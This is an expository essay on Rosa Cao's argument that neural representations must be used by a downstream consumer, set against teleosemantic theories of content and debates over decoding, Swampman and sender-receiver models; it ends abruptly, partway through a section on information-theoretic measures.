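# Rosa Cao's "Putting Representations to Use" and the consumer-based account of representation

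## Information, content and the idea of a consumer

A mental representation is a state inside an organism or a machine that is about something else. Neuroscientists appeal to such states to explain how a rat finds its way to food, and psychologists do so when they debate whether infants understand what other people believe. Neither discipline has an agreed account of what makes a physical state be about one thing rather than another, or about anything at all. According to one family of accounts, a state represents something because a further part of the system, downstream of that state, uses it as a guide to that thing. Rosa Cao, a Stanford philosopher who trained as a neuroscientist, defends a view of this kind in "Putting representations to use" (*Synthese*, April 2022). She argues that anyone who says an inner state represents something must show how something downstream uses its content.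 The view comes from a literature about forty years old, in which the same few examples recur, including monkeys that warn each other, a frog that snaps at flies, and a man created when lightning strikes a swamp.

### Why information cannot be wrong

The vehicle of a representation is the physical state that does the representing, such as ink on a page or a pattern of firing across some neurons. The content is what that state is about, and it can be right or wrong. In an example from Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a cook thinks that each dinner guest needs 150 grams of pasta. The vehicle is activity in the cook's brain, and the content concerns pasta. A state misrepresents when its content does not match how things are. If the cells that track a rat's position represent it as being in the wrong place, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food.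 The error is a mismatch with the outside world, and it seems to make no difference to how one cell's firing affects the next. Shea requires any good theory of content to explain how states can misrepresent.

Correlational information looks like a promising place to start. It is what one state reveals about another because the two vary together. Smoke coming from a window carries correlational information about fire because it raises the probability of fire:

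P(fire | smoke) > P(fire | no smoke)

Suppose somebody indoors is testing a smoke machine, and a passer-by sees the smoke and shouts "fire". The passer-by is mistaken, but there is no error in the smoke's information, which consists only in smoke being a type of event that makes fire more likely. Fred Dretske, who brought information theory into this debate, at first used a stricter definition, on which one state indicates another only if it makes the probability of the other one. On that definition, smoke without fire would not indicate fire at all, so there would still be no error. A map, by contrast, is wrong if it shows a bridge where there is none, and it may mislead a walker who relies on it.

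Information is also too plentiful, because any state correlates with many things. Shea points out that a neural state usually correlates most strongly with the neural states that are its immediate causes and effects, and more loosely with the objects it seems to be about. If we assigned content by the strongest correlation, we would therefore get the wrong content.

If a state represented whatever caused it, it could never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On this view, the fox helps fix what her state means, so the state means "cat or small fox" and Joan is right. Any other mistake would widen the content in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

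### Producers and consumers

Teleosemantic theories explain content by the functions of the systems that make or use representations. They appeal to functions because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Most teleosemanticists explain this with a historical account, on which a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier things of its type. Many of them hold that individual learning can also give things functions, as natural selection does.

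Ruth Millikan, whose first book on the subject appeared in 1984, developed the best-known consumer-based account. On her theory, a representation always stands between a producer, the mechanism that generates it, and a consumer, the downstream mechanism or agent that responds to it. Selection or learning has shaped the two to cooperate. The representation's content is what it had to correspond to on the past occasions when the consumer's response produced the benefits that explain why such consumers still exist.

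Vervet monkeys' alarm calls are the standard illustration. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980), in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, studied wild vervets in Kenya that give acoustically distinct calls to leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey that runs for a tree might have seen the leopard rather than responded to the call, so they played recorded calls from a hidden loudspeaker 88 times when no predator was around. The calls alone were enough to change the monkeys' behaviour. Snake calls made at least one monkey on the ground look down in 14 of 19 trials, compared with 1 of 19 for leopard calls. Leopard calls sent monkeys into trees in 8 of 19 trials, compared with 2 of 14 for eagle calls.

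Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses these monkeys to set out the theory. A consumer with some end E responds to a representation R with behaviour B. R represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E. In the monkeys' case, R is the eagle call, B is the listeners' looking up or running for cover, and E is survival. Looking up helps a monkey survive when an eagle is overhead, but not when a python is in the grass. C is therefore the presence of an eagle overhead, and the call means "eagle".

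This derivation does not depend on what prompted the call. If vervets also gave the eagle call to fast-moving clouds and low aeroplanes, it would still mean "eagle", and those calls would be false. Most eagle calls might even be false. Because a needless glance does little harm and missing an eagle can be fatal, selection could favour monkeys that call on very slight evidence, even though the benefit that keeps the call in use comes only from the occasions with a real eagle. Papineau compares sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although nearly all of them die without doing so. A consumer-based theory can therefore allow for error, which a theory based on correlation could not.

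The picture of vervet alarm calls as three words with fixed meanings is an idealisation, and research since 1980 has complicated it. Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015), in *Vervets revisited*, confirmed that the calls to the three predators differ in sound but noted that vervets give similar calls when they fight. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played male alarm barks to eight adult females of the South African subspecies, once during a clash with a neighbouring group and once in quiet conditions. During the clash the females looked towards the speaker for less time and scanned their surroundings less. If responses fix content and the response changes with the situation, then the bark by itself may have no single content. Millikan's theory can probably accommodate this, because it already treats a beaver's warning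 splash as a compound of the splash, its place and its time, and the surrounding situation could be added to the compound in the same way.

The same analysis applies inside one animal. A monkey's visual system can act as producer and its motor system as consumer, with a brain state passing between them. The consumer need not understand anything. If using a representation meant having a further thought about it, that thought would need content too, and the explanation would never end. Papineau avoids this regress by counting a consumer as interpreting a state when it acts in a way that suits the condition. Shea doubts that brains divide into parts that fit this description, citing Cao's 2012 work on neurons as receivers.

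Many representations come in systems, and for these Millikan relies on a mapping rule. For example, the direction and duration of a returning honeybee's waggle dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar. Two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away towards the sun. Selection has favoured the whole rule, so a dance that no bee has performed before can still have a definite content.

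### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving objects, which in its pond are mostly flies. The state in its visual system that triggers the snap could mean "fly", "frog food" or "small dark moving thing", and which of these it means determines what counts as a mistake. When the frog snaps at a drifting speck of dirt, the state misrepresents the speck if it means "frog food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

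An appeal to function does not obviously settle the matter. Jerry Fodor supposed that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, and nothing in the history of selection seems to favour either description. Even without that supposition, the function is hard to identify. The mechanism responded to small dark moving things, which let frogs catch them, which fed the frogs and kept them alive. Selection favoured the whole chain, and each link is a candidate for the function.

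Millikan's answer is based on what the consumer needs. The frog's prey-catching system has the function of feeding the frog, which required that the thing in front of it be food. Its colour and species did not matter as such, so the content is "frog food here, now". Critics object that this method puts too much into the content, since a healthy meal also required that the fly carry no infection and that no crow stand nearby. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of making states that map onto so specific a condition only if it were sensitive to signs of that condition, and it is not. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on the producer, and many readers took her theory to ignore the producer in fixing content, a reading Millikan rejects.

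Karen Neander's theory, which covers only sensory and perceptual states, bases content on the system that produces the representation. A state represents C if that system has the function of producing it in response to C, because of C's being C. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It does not respond to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. The content is therefore "small dark moving thing". Error is still possible, though rarer. A frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, and its visual state then misrepresents them.

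Martinez, reviewing Neander's 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, doubts that this removes the indeterminacy, because Neander's contents can be no more definite than facts about which property was the cause, and those facts shift with context. The scientists who first described the relevant cells in the frog wrote of a system for detecting "an accessible bug", which is a good description of what the cells respond to. Bergman would accept the indeterminacy as real, and compares it with vagueness.

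Which content we should assign depends largely on what we want it to explain. Neander defends "small dark moving thing" as the right content for explaining how a visual system processes its input. The case for it is strong there, because vision science works from visible features towards deeper properties. But an explanation of why snapping keeps frogs alive has to mention food. This difference matters for any consumer-based account, because the feature a cell responds to in an experiment may not be the content that its consumer fixes.

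### Shea's condition on the input

Shea accepts consumers in simple systems such as animal signalling, but argued in a 2007 paper, "Consumers Need Information", that they are not enough. We often explain success by truth, as when we say that a bee found nectar because the dance it followed was true. On Millikan's theory, however, a dance is true, roughly, if it occurs when the condition for the resulting flight to succeed is met. The explanation then comes close to saying that the flight succeeded because the conditions for its success were met. Shea likens this to saying that a pill sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

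The remedy is to add a condition on the input. A state represents C only if it meets the consumer's requirement and also carries correlational information about C, and only if the fact that it has carried that information helps to explain why the system exists. Correlation is defined without reference to success, so this condition should remove the circularity.

Artiga's *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* gives the fullest defence of the original theory. Artiga argues that content depends on past successes, while the success to be explained is a present one. In the same way, a heart's function can help to explain why it is pumping now, although the function comes from ancestral hearts. Shea had anticipated this reply and denied that defining content by past successes makes the explanation any more substantial. Artiga's argument from novelty is harder to answer. When a bee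 performs a dance for the first time, calling the dance true cannot just mean grouping it with earlier successes of the same dance, because there were none. The example also raises a problem for Shea's input condition, because if that first dance is false, it has never correlated with nectar at the right spot and the condition would leave it without content.

Artiga also questions whether correlation can explain successful behaviour. Males of one firefly species fly towards the flashes of females, and a predatory species imitates those flashes. The male's brain state raises both the probability that a mate is present and the probability that a predator is, so the information it carries hardly explains why a given approach ended well. Millikan, replying to Shea in the same journal issue, likewise denied that explaining success by truth requires any reference to natural information.

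The two sides differ less in practice than the argument suggests. A consumer could hardly have benefited from a state that never occurred together with the condition the consumer needed, and Millikan later held that representations produced in the normal way do carry information about their contents. The two sides disagree about whether that information is part of what content is. The example of the novel dance suggests that Shea's condition is too strong if it applies to each signal separately, and more plausible if it applies to the system as a whole.

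### Swampman

The other standing objection is to making function and content depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, walks, talks and greets Davidson's friends, who notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and no past, so its parts have no functions on a historical account of function, and its brain states have no content on standard teleosemantics. Most people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts about anything.

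Millikan replies that intuition is a poor guide to the nature of scientific kinds. A real kind, in Millikan's sense, supports reliable generalisations for a reason. People resemble one another because they share an evolutionary history, whereas Swampman resembles them by accident. *What really lives in the swamp*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy of Science*, accepts that Swampman therefore cannot serve as an example of a representing creature, but uses the story differently. Just as researchers remove a brain area to learn whether an animal needs it for a task, one can imagine removing history and ask whether the explanations of cognitive science would work any less well without it.

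Shea has a better answer to that question than Millikan does. Content helps to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, but at the instant of Swampman's creation nothing makes one movement a success and another a failure, so there is nothing for content to explain and its absence is no loss. Shea acknowledges that this defence holds only briefly. Swampman will soon start to learn from feedback and do things that keep it alive, and some of its behaviour will then count as successful by the standard of its own short past. History still matters on this view, but a few days of it may be enough, and anyone who requires evolutionary ancestry has yet to explain why.

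## Cao's argument that representations must be used

In *Putting representations to use*, Cao argues that whether there are representations in the brain depends on what we mean by the word and what we want representations to do, both as causes inside a system and as parts of an explanation. Ideally, she would like an account that helps neuroscientists work in two directions. Those who start from the physical events leading up to a behaviour could work out which events play a representational role and what content they have. Those who start from a psychological model that posits a representation could work out what to look for in the brain. For example, if a model of a rat's navigation includes a record of where the food is, the account should help researchers find the cells that serve as this record and set aside cells whose firing merely varies with the food's location.

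### Why neuroscience might need representations

Neuroscience may not need the notion of representation. In *What are representations for?*, a talk from a 2022 workshop in Dublin, Cao points out that one can describe a brain and its behaviour in purely physical terms. She quotes the neuroscientist Florian Engert, who says that spikes go in and spikes come out, so the problem is just to translate one set of spikes into another. A complete translation would predict every movement of the rat's muscles without mentioning food.

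Cao suggests that representations might connect this sort of description with a psychological one. We can say that the rat turned left because certain cells fired, or because it remembered where the food was. If we say that the cells represent the food's location, we are claiming that both explanations describe the same process. A more modest suggestion is that "representation" is convenient shorthand for long and complicated lists of physical states. Cao also asks whether the term now has too many meanings to be useful.

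A notion of representation that explains behavior would combine a physical vehicle, the information it carries, and a function. Cao remarks that theorists who combine these, including Dretske and Shea, differ mainly in what they mean by function. Information alone is therefore not enough to explain behavior. Suppose the firing of cells in a rat's brain closely matches the location of food. If nothing that controls the rat's turning responds to those cells, their firing does not explain why the rat turns.

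### Information that nothing uses

Neuroscientists often look for representations by decoding, which means training a statistical model to predict a feature of the world from neural activity. If a model can tell from a brain scan whether someone is looking at a face or a house, they may conclude that the scanned activity represents faces and houses. Philosophers of neuroscience call this inference the decoder's dictum: if we can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, we have strong evidence about what the pattern represents. The philosophers who named it think it is false and that decodability is a poor guide to content, although they also propose a better version of it.

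Decoders succeed in too many parts of the brain for the dictum to be reliable. *What Decoding Can't Do* (Weiskopf, 2021) mentions a study that decoded the processing of reinforcement from 30% of all voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures. These voxels were in virtually every major division of the brain. It would be rash to conclude that almost every part of the brain has the function of representing reward.

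The retina's output contains information about which object a person is looking at, and a sufficiently complicated decoder could extract it. Yet few neuroscientists would say that the retina represents a teapot when someone looks at one. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), which Cao co-authored, explains that researchers often avoid this conclusion by allowing only simple decoders, usually linear ones. A linear decoder roughly approximates what the next stage of the brain could extract, but its success shows only that the information is in a form the brain could use, not that the brain uses it.

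Cao cites an experiment by Francis Willett and colleagues (2021), who decoded handwriting from the motor cortex of a man whose hand was paralysed after a spinal cord injury. He had electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. He imagined writing letters with a pen, and a neural network turned the activity into text at 90 characters a minute, with about 94% of them correct. This is impressive engineering, and it does not matter to the engineers whether their decoder resembles anything in the brain. They built a new consumer of the activity. Its accuracy shows that the activity differs reliably from letter to letter, but not whether the man's own brain relies on those differences, or on which of them. There is good reason, independent of the decoder, to think that motor cortex guides the hand.

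The same gap can exist when researchers record single cells. Cao also cites research reporting that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, encode the value of the goods offered to an animal and of the one it chooses. The researchers took this to suggest that an economic choice is essentially a choice between goods rather than between actions. That conclusion follows only if the mechanism that makes the choice relies on those neurons.

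Some neuroscientists already accept this point. *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex*, a paper on how the brain stores the sounds of words, distinguishes latent information from functional representation, which must influence later processing as well as differ between stimuli. Cao and the critics of the decoder's dictum therefore agree that information can be decodable without being represented, but the critics are concerned with how good decoding is as evidence of representation, while Cao is concerned with what counts as a representation.

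### What downstream use adds

The usual way to find out whether something downstream relies on a state is to intervene on the state and see what changes as a result. Cao made this point in 2025 on the podcast *Brain Inspired*, in an episode Paul Middlebrooks published as *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* She said that researchers should look for "difference-makers" by manipulating the brain and seeing what changes at the psychological level, and that this gives a stronger explanation than correlation does.

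John Krakauer, a neuroscientist and stroke neurologist at Johns Hopkins, objected that strokes already provide causal evidence of this kind. Neurologists know where a lesion will take away a person's language, but this tells them very little about how the brain produces language. Cao agreed that a lesion mostly helps to explain strokes. She said that explaining language requires manipulations that change particular things about it. Cutting a computer's power cable also stops it from displaying a photograph, but the cable doesn't represent the photograph. The evidence has to link specific differences in the vehicle to specific differences in what the system does.

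Another experiment on Cao's reference list comes much closer to this. Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues (2013) genetically labelled the cells in part of a mouse's hippocampus that were active while the mouse explored one box, so that light could later reactivate them. They then put the mouse in a different box and shocked its feet while using light to reactivate those cells. When the mouse returned to the first box, where it had never been shocked, it froze in fear. It did not show the same fear in a third box. The activity of those cells had evidently stood in for the first box when the mouse learned what to fear.

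A decoder could have found that these cells fire differently in different boxes. The intervention also showed that the mouse's learning mechanism treats their firing as a sign of one particular box. The content could still be the box itself, its smell, or the experience of being there. To narrow this down, researchers would have to vary those features separately and see which one the fear depends on.

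Downstream use also makes it possible for a representation to be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first, the person reaches left for things on the right. Their visual activity carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's. It counts as wrong only in relation to the reaching, which still relies on it as it did before the glasses. With practice, the person may learn to reach correctly. If this happens because the motor system has learned to respond differently to the same visual activity, a consumer-based account implies that the activity's content has changed.

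### What kind of condition use is

The demand for use could mean that an unused state is not a representation at all, or that use determines which content a representation has. It could also be a rule about evidence, that nobody should say a state represents something before showing what uses it. These claims are distinct, since a brain state may guide an animal's behaviour for years before any scientist shows that it does, and a scientist may show that a state affects behaviour without knowing its content.

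Cao wants an account that assigns both a representational role and a content to states that really do play that role, and she recommends such an account for its methodological value. Ward (2026) cites her article for the condition that a state represents if and only if it has the right functional role in the system it belongs to. Mace's *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* cites it for the point that, to show that something reliably serves as a vehicle, researchers have to identify it again at different times, in different brains and in different laboratories.

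The rule about evidence follows from the condition on being a representation. If a state has to play a certain role to represent, then anyone who says that it represents something has to show that it plays that role. Millikan's theory also derives content from what the consumer needs, but the condition doesn't require this. One could accept that every representation needs a consumer and still follow Neander in deriving content from the producer.

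Not just any kind of use is enough, however. Cao writes on one of her Dublin slides that not all useful biological processes involve representations. Krakauer's example of the stretch reflex shows why someone might want this restriction. A sensor in a muscle responds to stretching, and the spinal cord uses its signal to make the muscle contract. Physiologists seldom say that the sensor represents the muscle's length, even though the signal carries information that the spinal cord relies on. Cao's slides include the philosopher Kim Sterelny's distinction between systems that merely detect something and "decoupled" representations, which track the world without having the function of controlling any particular behaviour. A rat's record of where the food is can guide it there from any starting point, or lead it to stay away if a cat is there too. Ward defends a similar requirement for states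 that direct behaviour rather than describe the world. Such a requirement would exclude the reflex, but it would also exclude the frog's snap and perhaps the vervets' calls, which are the standard examples in the literature on consumers.

### Egan's reading

Frances Egan, a philosopher at Rutgers who also took part in the podcast, draws a different lesson from Cao's article. A frog's snap results from a complicated causal process that includes events in the pond, light reaching the eye, and a great deal of brain activity. Egan credits Cao with the point that calling one state a representation of a bug picks out the part of this process that matters for what we are trying to explain.

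Egan uses the point to support her own theory, summarised in *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. On this theory, a computational explanation describes physical states, the mathematical function they compute, and the correlations between those states and the animal's normal surroundings. These are enough to explain why the animal succeeds. Content is an informal "gloss" that scientists add for their own purposes, such as sorting the mechanism's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. Scientists may interpret the frog's state as "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", depending on whether they want to explain the frog's place in its environment, its survival or its prey-catching mechanism. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan argues that even Shea's theory arrives at definite contents only by relying on such purposes.

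Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think that Cao's argument goes further than Egan's view, which treats vehicles as real and only content as a gloss. They expect Egan's view to collapse into either full realism or pragmatism about both vehicles and contents, and they give Cao's article as an example of the latter. Their reason is that researchers find a vehicle by looking for activity that correlates with what they take its content to be, and then revise their ideas of the vehicle, the content and the function together. Researchers may end up identifying the vehicle with the timing of spikes instead of their rate, or with a whole population of cells instead of one. Egan grants in her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that identifying a vehicle requires looking for a stimulus feature or an aspect of behaviour. But she denies elsewhere that an explanation must mention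 content just because scientists describe what they want to explain in those terms.

The pragmatist reading has some support, since Cao says that the answer depends on what we want representations to do for us. But she also wants to find the states that "in fact" play a representational role, a phrase that a pragmatist about everything would struggle to accept. The two remarks are compatible if we choose what to explain and facts about the brain then determine which states explain it. We can choose to explain the frog's survival or its visual processing, but our choice doesn't affect whether the snapping mechanism responds to a given cell. If the mechanism doesn't respond to it, no purpose of ours makes that cell part of the explanation.

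This does not refute Egan, who could accept every fact about what responds to what and still regard content as a gloss on those facts. Requiring that representations be used does limit which glosses are good. But an argument for realism about content would also have to show that the consumer determines what the state is about independently of our interests, and the frog example illustrates how hard that is.

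### Stored files, dormant memories and a buried map

The claim that representations must be used raises the question of whether they exist when nobody is using them. Krakauer took the strictest view on the podcast, which is that representation happens only at a conscious moment of use. He said that a closed computer contains no Word document, only information that the computer can turn into one. Likewise, on his view, the telephone number of someone's childhood home is not a representation while that person is thinking of something else.

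Cao replied that there is definitely a document in the computer, and that she still has her memories when she is not recalling them. She distinguished unstructured information, which the system could never use, from information in a standard format that the system can retrieve at any time. If a well-established mechanism consistently turns a stored state into a current representation, the stored state is already a representation, though not a current one. She added that when we worry about Alzheimer's disease, we worry that memories will not be there to retrieve.

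A state meets Cao's requirement if it belongs to a system that regularly uses states of that kind, even if nothing is using the state now. This is a reasonable position, and without it we could not appeal to stored information to explain how people remember things.

Edouard Machery, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, gave a harder example. He imagined burying a map of Paris in his garden, where no one will ever use it. It is still a map of Paris. Krakauer agreed, saying that drawing the map had fixed the representation on paper, but he denied that the same holds for a map that someone has in mind and has not finished drawing. Cao's remarks about retrieval do not quite cover the buried map, because nothing will retrieve it. They could cover it if the relevant mechanism is people's general ability to read maps, which survives the burial. A historical theory of function also handles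 the case easily, because on that theory the buried map, like the sperm in Papineau's example, keeps its function even if it never performs it.

The two answers differ once the ability to read the thing is also lost. Baker and colleagues mention an encrypted file, which one could say represents its original contents only for those who have the key and can decrypt it. Suppose somebody destroys the only key. On a historical theory, the file still has its content because of what people made it for. If a representation has to be retrievable, the file is no longer one, even though its bits are unchanged. A brain disease might likewise leave the traces of a memory intact but destroy the means of recalling it. Cao's comments suggest that such a trace would no longer be a representation, but many people would rather say that the patient still has the memory and can't retrieve it.

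At the end of the episode, Cao described the work that became *Use and usability* and said that, on all the different notions of representation, representations "have to be used and they have to be usable". The published paper is more permissive. It describes a state that contains highly relevant, easily decodable information but has no effect on behaviour, and leaves open whether this is a representation, since researchers in different fields would answer differently.

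### Four notions and one word

That permissiveness fits Cao's general attitude to the word "representation". In Dublin, Cao distinguished at least four notions of representation, each with its own role in explanation.

| Notion | Who mainly uses it | Role in explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A person's thoughts and experiences, open to introspection | Everyone, in daily life | What neuroscience has to explain, though it may itself explain behaviour |
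| A pattern of neural activity that varies with something of interest | Neuroscientists | A name for complex physical events |
| Anything that plays a certain functional role, such as carrying information for a user | Philosophers and psychologists | A possible bridge between mechanism and psychology |
| A scheme that maps a class of contents onto a class of physical states | Computational researchers | An abstract mapping that is useful because it is systematic |

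Of the four notions of representation, only that of a functional role requires a user. A neuroscientist who calls a pattern of activity a representation, meaning only that it varies with the stimulus, does not have to find a consumer. But writers switch between the notions without noticing. As an exercise, Cao gave her audience a textbook passage on vision, which says that about a hundred million photoreceptors give a "bulky and awkward representation" of the visual world and that later stages build more useful ones. The word comes up several times in a few lines, and by Cao's count its meaning shifts between at least three of the four notions.

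Cao nevertheless said on Middlebrooks's podcast that neuroscientists should be free to keep using the word "representation" for things that have little to do with mental representation. She objects to equivocation, in which evidence for a representation in one sense is treated as an explanation that requires a representation in another. Her example was philosophers who read in the neuroscience literature that there are neural representations and conclude that science has vindicated talk of thoughts and experiences. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa share her caution about definitions, and warn in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that defining a term too early can suggest a precision that does not exist.

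Krakauer doubted that such tolerance works in practice, and said that students had told him the double meaning confused them. Luis Favela, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Indiana University who had surveyed researchers about the term with Machery, asked why people don't just say which meaning of "representation" they intend. Doing so would be clearer and would not weaken Cao's argument, because her demand does not depend on the word. A researcher who writes only that some cells "correlate with" the location of food, and then uses this to explain why the rat turned left, still has to show that whatever controls the turn relies on those cells.

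## Finding the consumers inside a brain

On Cao's account, researchers who say that some cells in a rat's brain represent the location of food have to find out what relies on those cells. This is harder than identifying who responds to an alarm call. When a vervet monkey calls, the listeners are separate animals, and an observer can watch them run for a tree. A cell in the rat's hippocampus passes signals to many other cells, which pass signals to many more, and some of these connect back to the first cell. All of these cells are downstream of the first, but it isn't obvious which of them, if any, use its firing as a guide to food.

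### Blood vessels and little people

If a consumer is anything that a state regularly affects, consumers are far too easy to find. When neurons fire more, the small blood vessels near them widen and bring more oxygen. The vessels evolved to respond reliably in this way, but nobody thinks that firing in the rat's hippocampus represents food for them. A teleosemanticist can reply that the consumer's needs fix the content, so for the vessels the firing means at most that the tissue nearby needs oxygen. This reply avoids the absurd content about food, but it still makes the firing a representation for the vessels.

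The philosopher William Ramsey has raised a similar objection to the idea that a state represents whatever it reliably responds to. As *Representation Re-construed* recounts his argument, this idea implies that rusting iron represents the presence of water and oxygen. Ramsey concludes that cognitive scientists are working with a bad concept. *Representation Re-construed* agrees that the result is absurd but doubts that Ramsey has described the scientists' concept charitably, since they do not say that a gun's firing pin represents anything.

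Requiring a consumer to understand the signal would restart the regress that Papineau's theory is meant to avoid, because a "decision centre" that understood signals from the rat's hippocampus would be a little person in the head. Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker argued in 2003 that all talk of brain parts understanding things is confused, because words like "think" and "perceive" apply to whole persons and not to their parts. Most philosophers of mind now find this too strict, but they still need a description of a consumer that excludes the blood vessels without requiring understanding.

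### Cao's competent and flexible receivers

Cao proposed conditions of this kind in "A teleosemantic approach to information in the brain" (*Biology and Philosophy*, 2012), a decade before *Putting representations to use*. The paper starts from sender-receiver models, which go back to David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis's simple case, as Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, describe it, was Paul Revere's lantern code: one lantern if the British came by land, two if they came by sea. The person with the lanterns can see the troops and the person watching for the lanterns can act. As *Primates, Cephalopods, and the Evolution of Communication* (2019) sets out the model, one rule maps states of the world to messages and another maps messages to acts:

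state of the world → message → act

Lewis assumed that both parties are rational, want the same outcome and know that they do, which explains why they keep to their rules.

Neurons cannot have common knowledge, so teleosemantic versions of the model, such as Millikan's, replace it with the functions of the sender and the receiver. Artiga points out in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* that any kind of mechanism can in principle play either part. The model therefore seems to fit the familiar picture of the brain, in which neurons send each other information as brief electrical pulses called action potentials, or spikes.

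Cao argues that this picture is less appealing than it looks, because a system has to meet two further requirements before its signals carry semantic information, meaning information with content. The receiver must be competent, which Cao defines as being able to use the signals it receives to extract rewards from its environment. It must also be somewhat flexible in how it responds to a given signal.

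A vervet meets both requirements. Responding to eagle calls keeps it from being eaten, and the playback experiments during clashes between groups suggest that its response to an alarm can vary with the situation. A single neuron meets the requirements much less well. Suppose that a cell in the rat's motor cortex receives a burst of signals and fires, which helps to turn the rat towards food. When the rat eats, the cell gets glucose, but so does every other cell in the body, including those that took no part. It is therefore hard to say what reward the neuron got from its environment by responding as it did. The neuron also has little choice of response, since it either fires or doesn't, depending mostly on its input.

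Cao concludes that signalling between single neurons is "only weakly semantic at best". Patterns of neural activity may carry a lot of correlational information about the outside world, but neurons have little or no access to semantic information about it. Genuine representation of the world requires a receiver at the level of the whole organism, and any particular set of neurons contributes only a little to that receiver.

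The conclusion depends on how strictly one applies the two requirements. Neurons change their responses with experience, as the connections between them strengthen and weaken, which is a kind of flexibility. One could also treat the chemical signals that follow a reward as part of a neuron's environment. Cao's phrase "weakly semantic" allows for such cases. It is much harder to argue that a neuron's interactions with neighbouring neurons give it access to anything about food.

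In *Signaling in the Brain* (2014), Cao questioned whether neurons are the right candidates for consumers. If the brain's function is to process signals, its functional units are whatever sends and receives them. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, fit the usual account of action potentials better than whole neurons do, and astrocytes, which are not neurons, may also signal. A researcher who assumes that the next neuron is the consumer is therefore assuming an answer to an open question.

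Others place the consumer inside the organism. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* says that the sender-receiver structure "naturally applies" to states that pass between cognitive mechanisms within one organism. Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, goes further and assigns each firing cell its own meaning. Edwards gives the example of a neon sign, which may stand for a popular drink but works as a representation only if it provides an input to somebody in the street. That input has to arrive at a specific place. This is a fair difficulty for Cao's view, because signals in the brain arrive at particular cells and never at "the organism" in general. The most likely answer is that a system counts as a receiver in Cao's sense because of what it can achieve by using signals, and it can achieve things as a whole even though its inputs arrive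 at its parts.

Biologists' use of these words does not settle the dispute. Rorot (2025) argues that "communication" has one core meaning whether biologists apply it to cells, tissues or whole organisms, and that it always involves a sender, a receiver and a signal. But that meaning describes a causal structure, so a cell can be a receiver even if the signal represents nothing about the world to it.

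The 2012 conclusion is compatible with the search for vehicles in *Putting representations to use*, since a pattern of firing in the hippocampus can be the vehicle even if its user is the rat. The earlier paper does rule out ending the search once some other neuron is shown to respond to the pattern. In later remarks, Cao neither repeats nor withdraws the demand for an organism-level receiver. In the 2022 Dublin talk, Cao wrote of "carrying info for a user" without saying what sort of thing the user must be. But the interventions Cao recommended in 2025 fit the older view, since they are meant to reveal changes in what the whole animal does or thinks.

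### Can neuroscience tell senders from receivers?

Peter Godfrey-Smith has raised the related worry that, in a large network, one could describe any neuron's firing as a signal, as the reception of a signal or as the sending of another one, depending on how one divides up the network. Artiga finds similar passages in Cao's papers and thinks they exaggerate the problem. Anatomists and physiologists already divide the brain into working parts on good evidence, and test hypotheses about which part sends signals to which.

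Artiga's example is face recognition. On one hypothesis, a region called the occipital face area first detects a face and passes its output to the fusiform face area, which identifies whose face it is. On a rival hypothesis, the fusiform area first makes a rough classification and the occipital area then analyses the details. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that they are looking at a face, which counts against the first hypothesis. Researchers in this debate seldom use the words "sender" and "receiver", but they disagree about which region plays which role, and evidence can favour one answer.

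This is a good reply to the charge that any choice of receiver is arbitrary, but it does not show that the receiving region is competent in Cao's sense. We may learn from the patients' brains that signals travel from one area to the other without learning whether either area gains anything by its response or only the person does.

Artiga also concedes that the simple model of one sender and one receiver does not fit most of the brain. A region may have many inputs and outputs, some states have no direct connection to the senses or behaviour, and signals travel in loops. Artiga proposes borrowing more complicated signalling models from evolutionary game theory. These models may describe which parts of a brain signal to which others, but someone would still have to show that the parts of a real brain have the functions they are given in the models.

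### How neuroscientists test for use

Neuroscientists study representation even though philosophers have not agreed on what a receiver is. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence that neuroscientists already offer for representation into four kinds. They illustrate these with an imaginary experiment in which a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. The experiment tests whether some neural response r represents an apple's ripeness, s. The apple's other features, such as its colour, are labelled n, and the person's decision is labelled b.

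The response is sensitive to ripeness if one can infer ripeness from it. It is specific if ripeness explains most of its variation, and invariant if, among equally ripe apples, it does not vary with colour or anything else. Information theory provides measures of all three, using entropy H (how uncertain a variable is) and mutual information I (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another):

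sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

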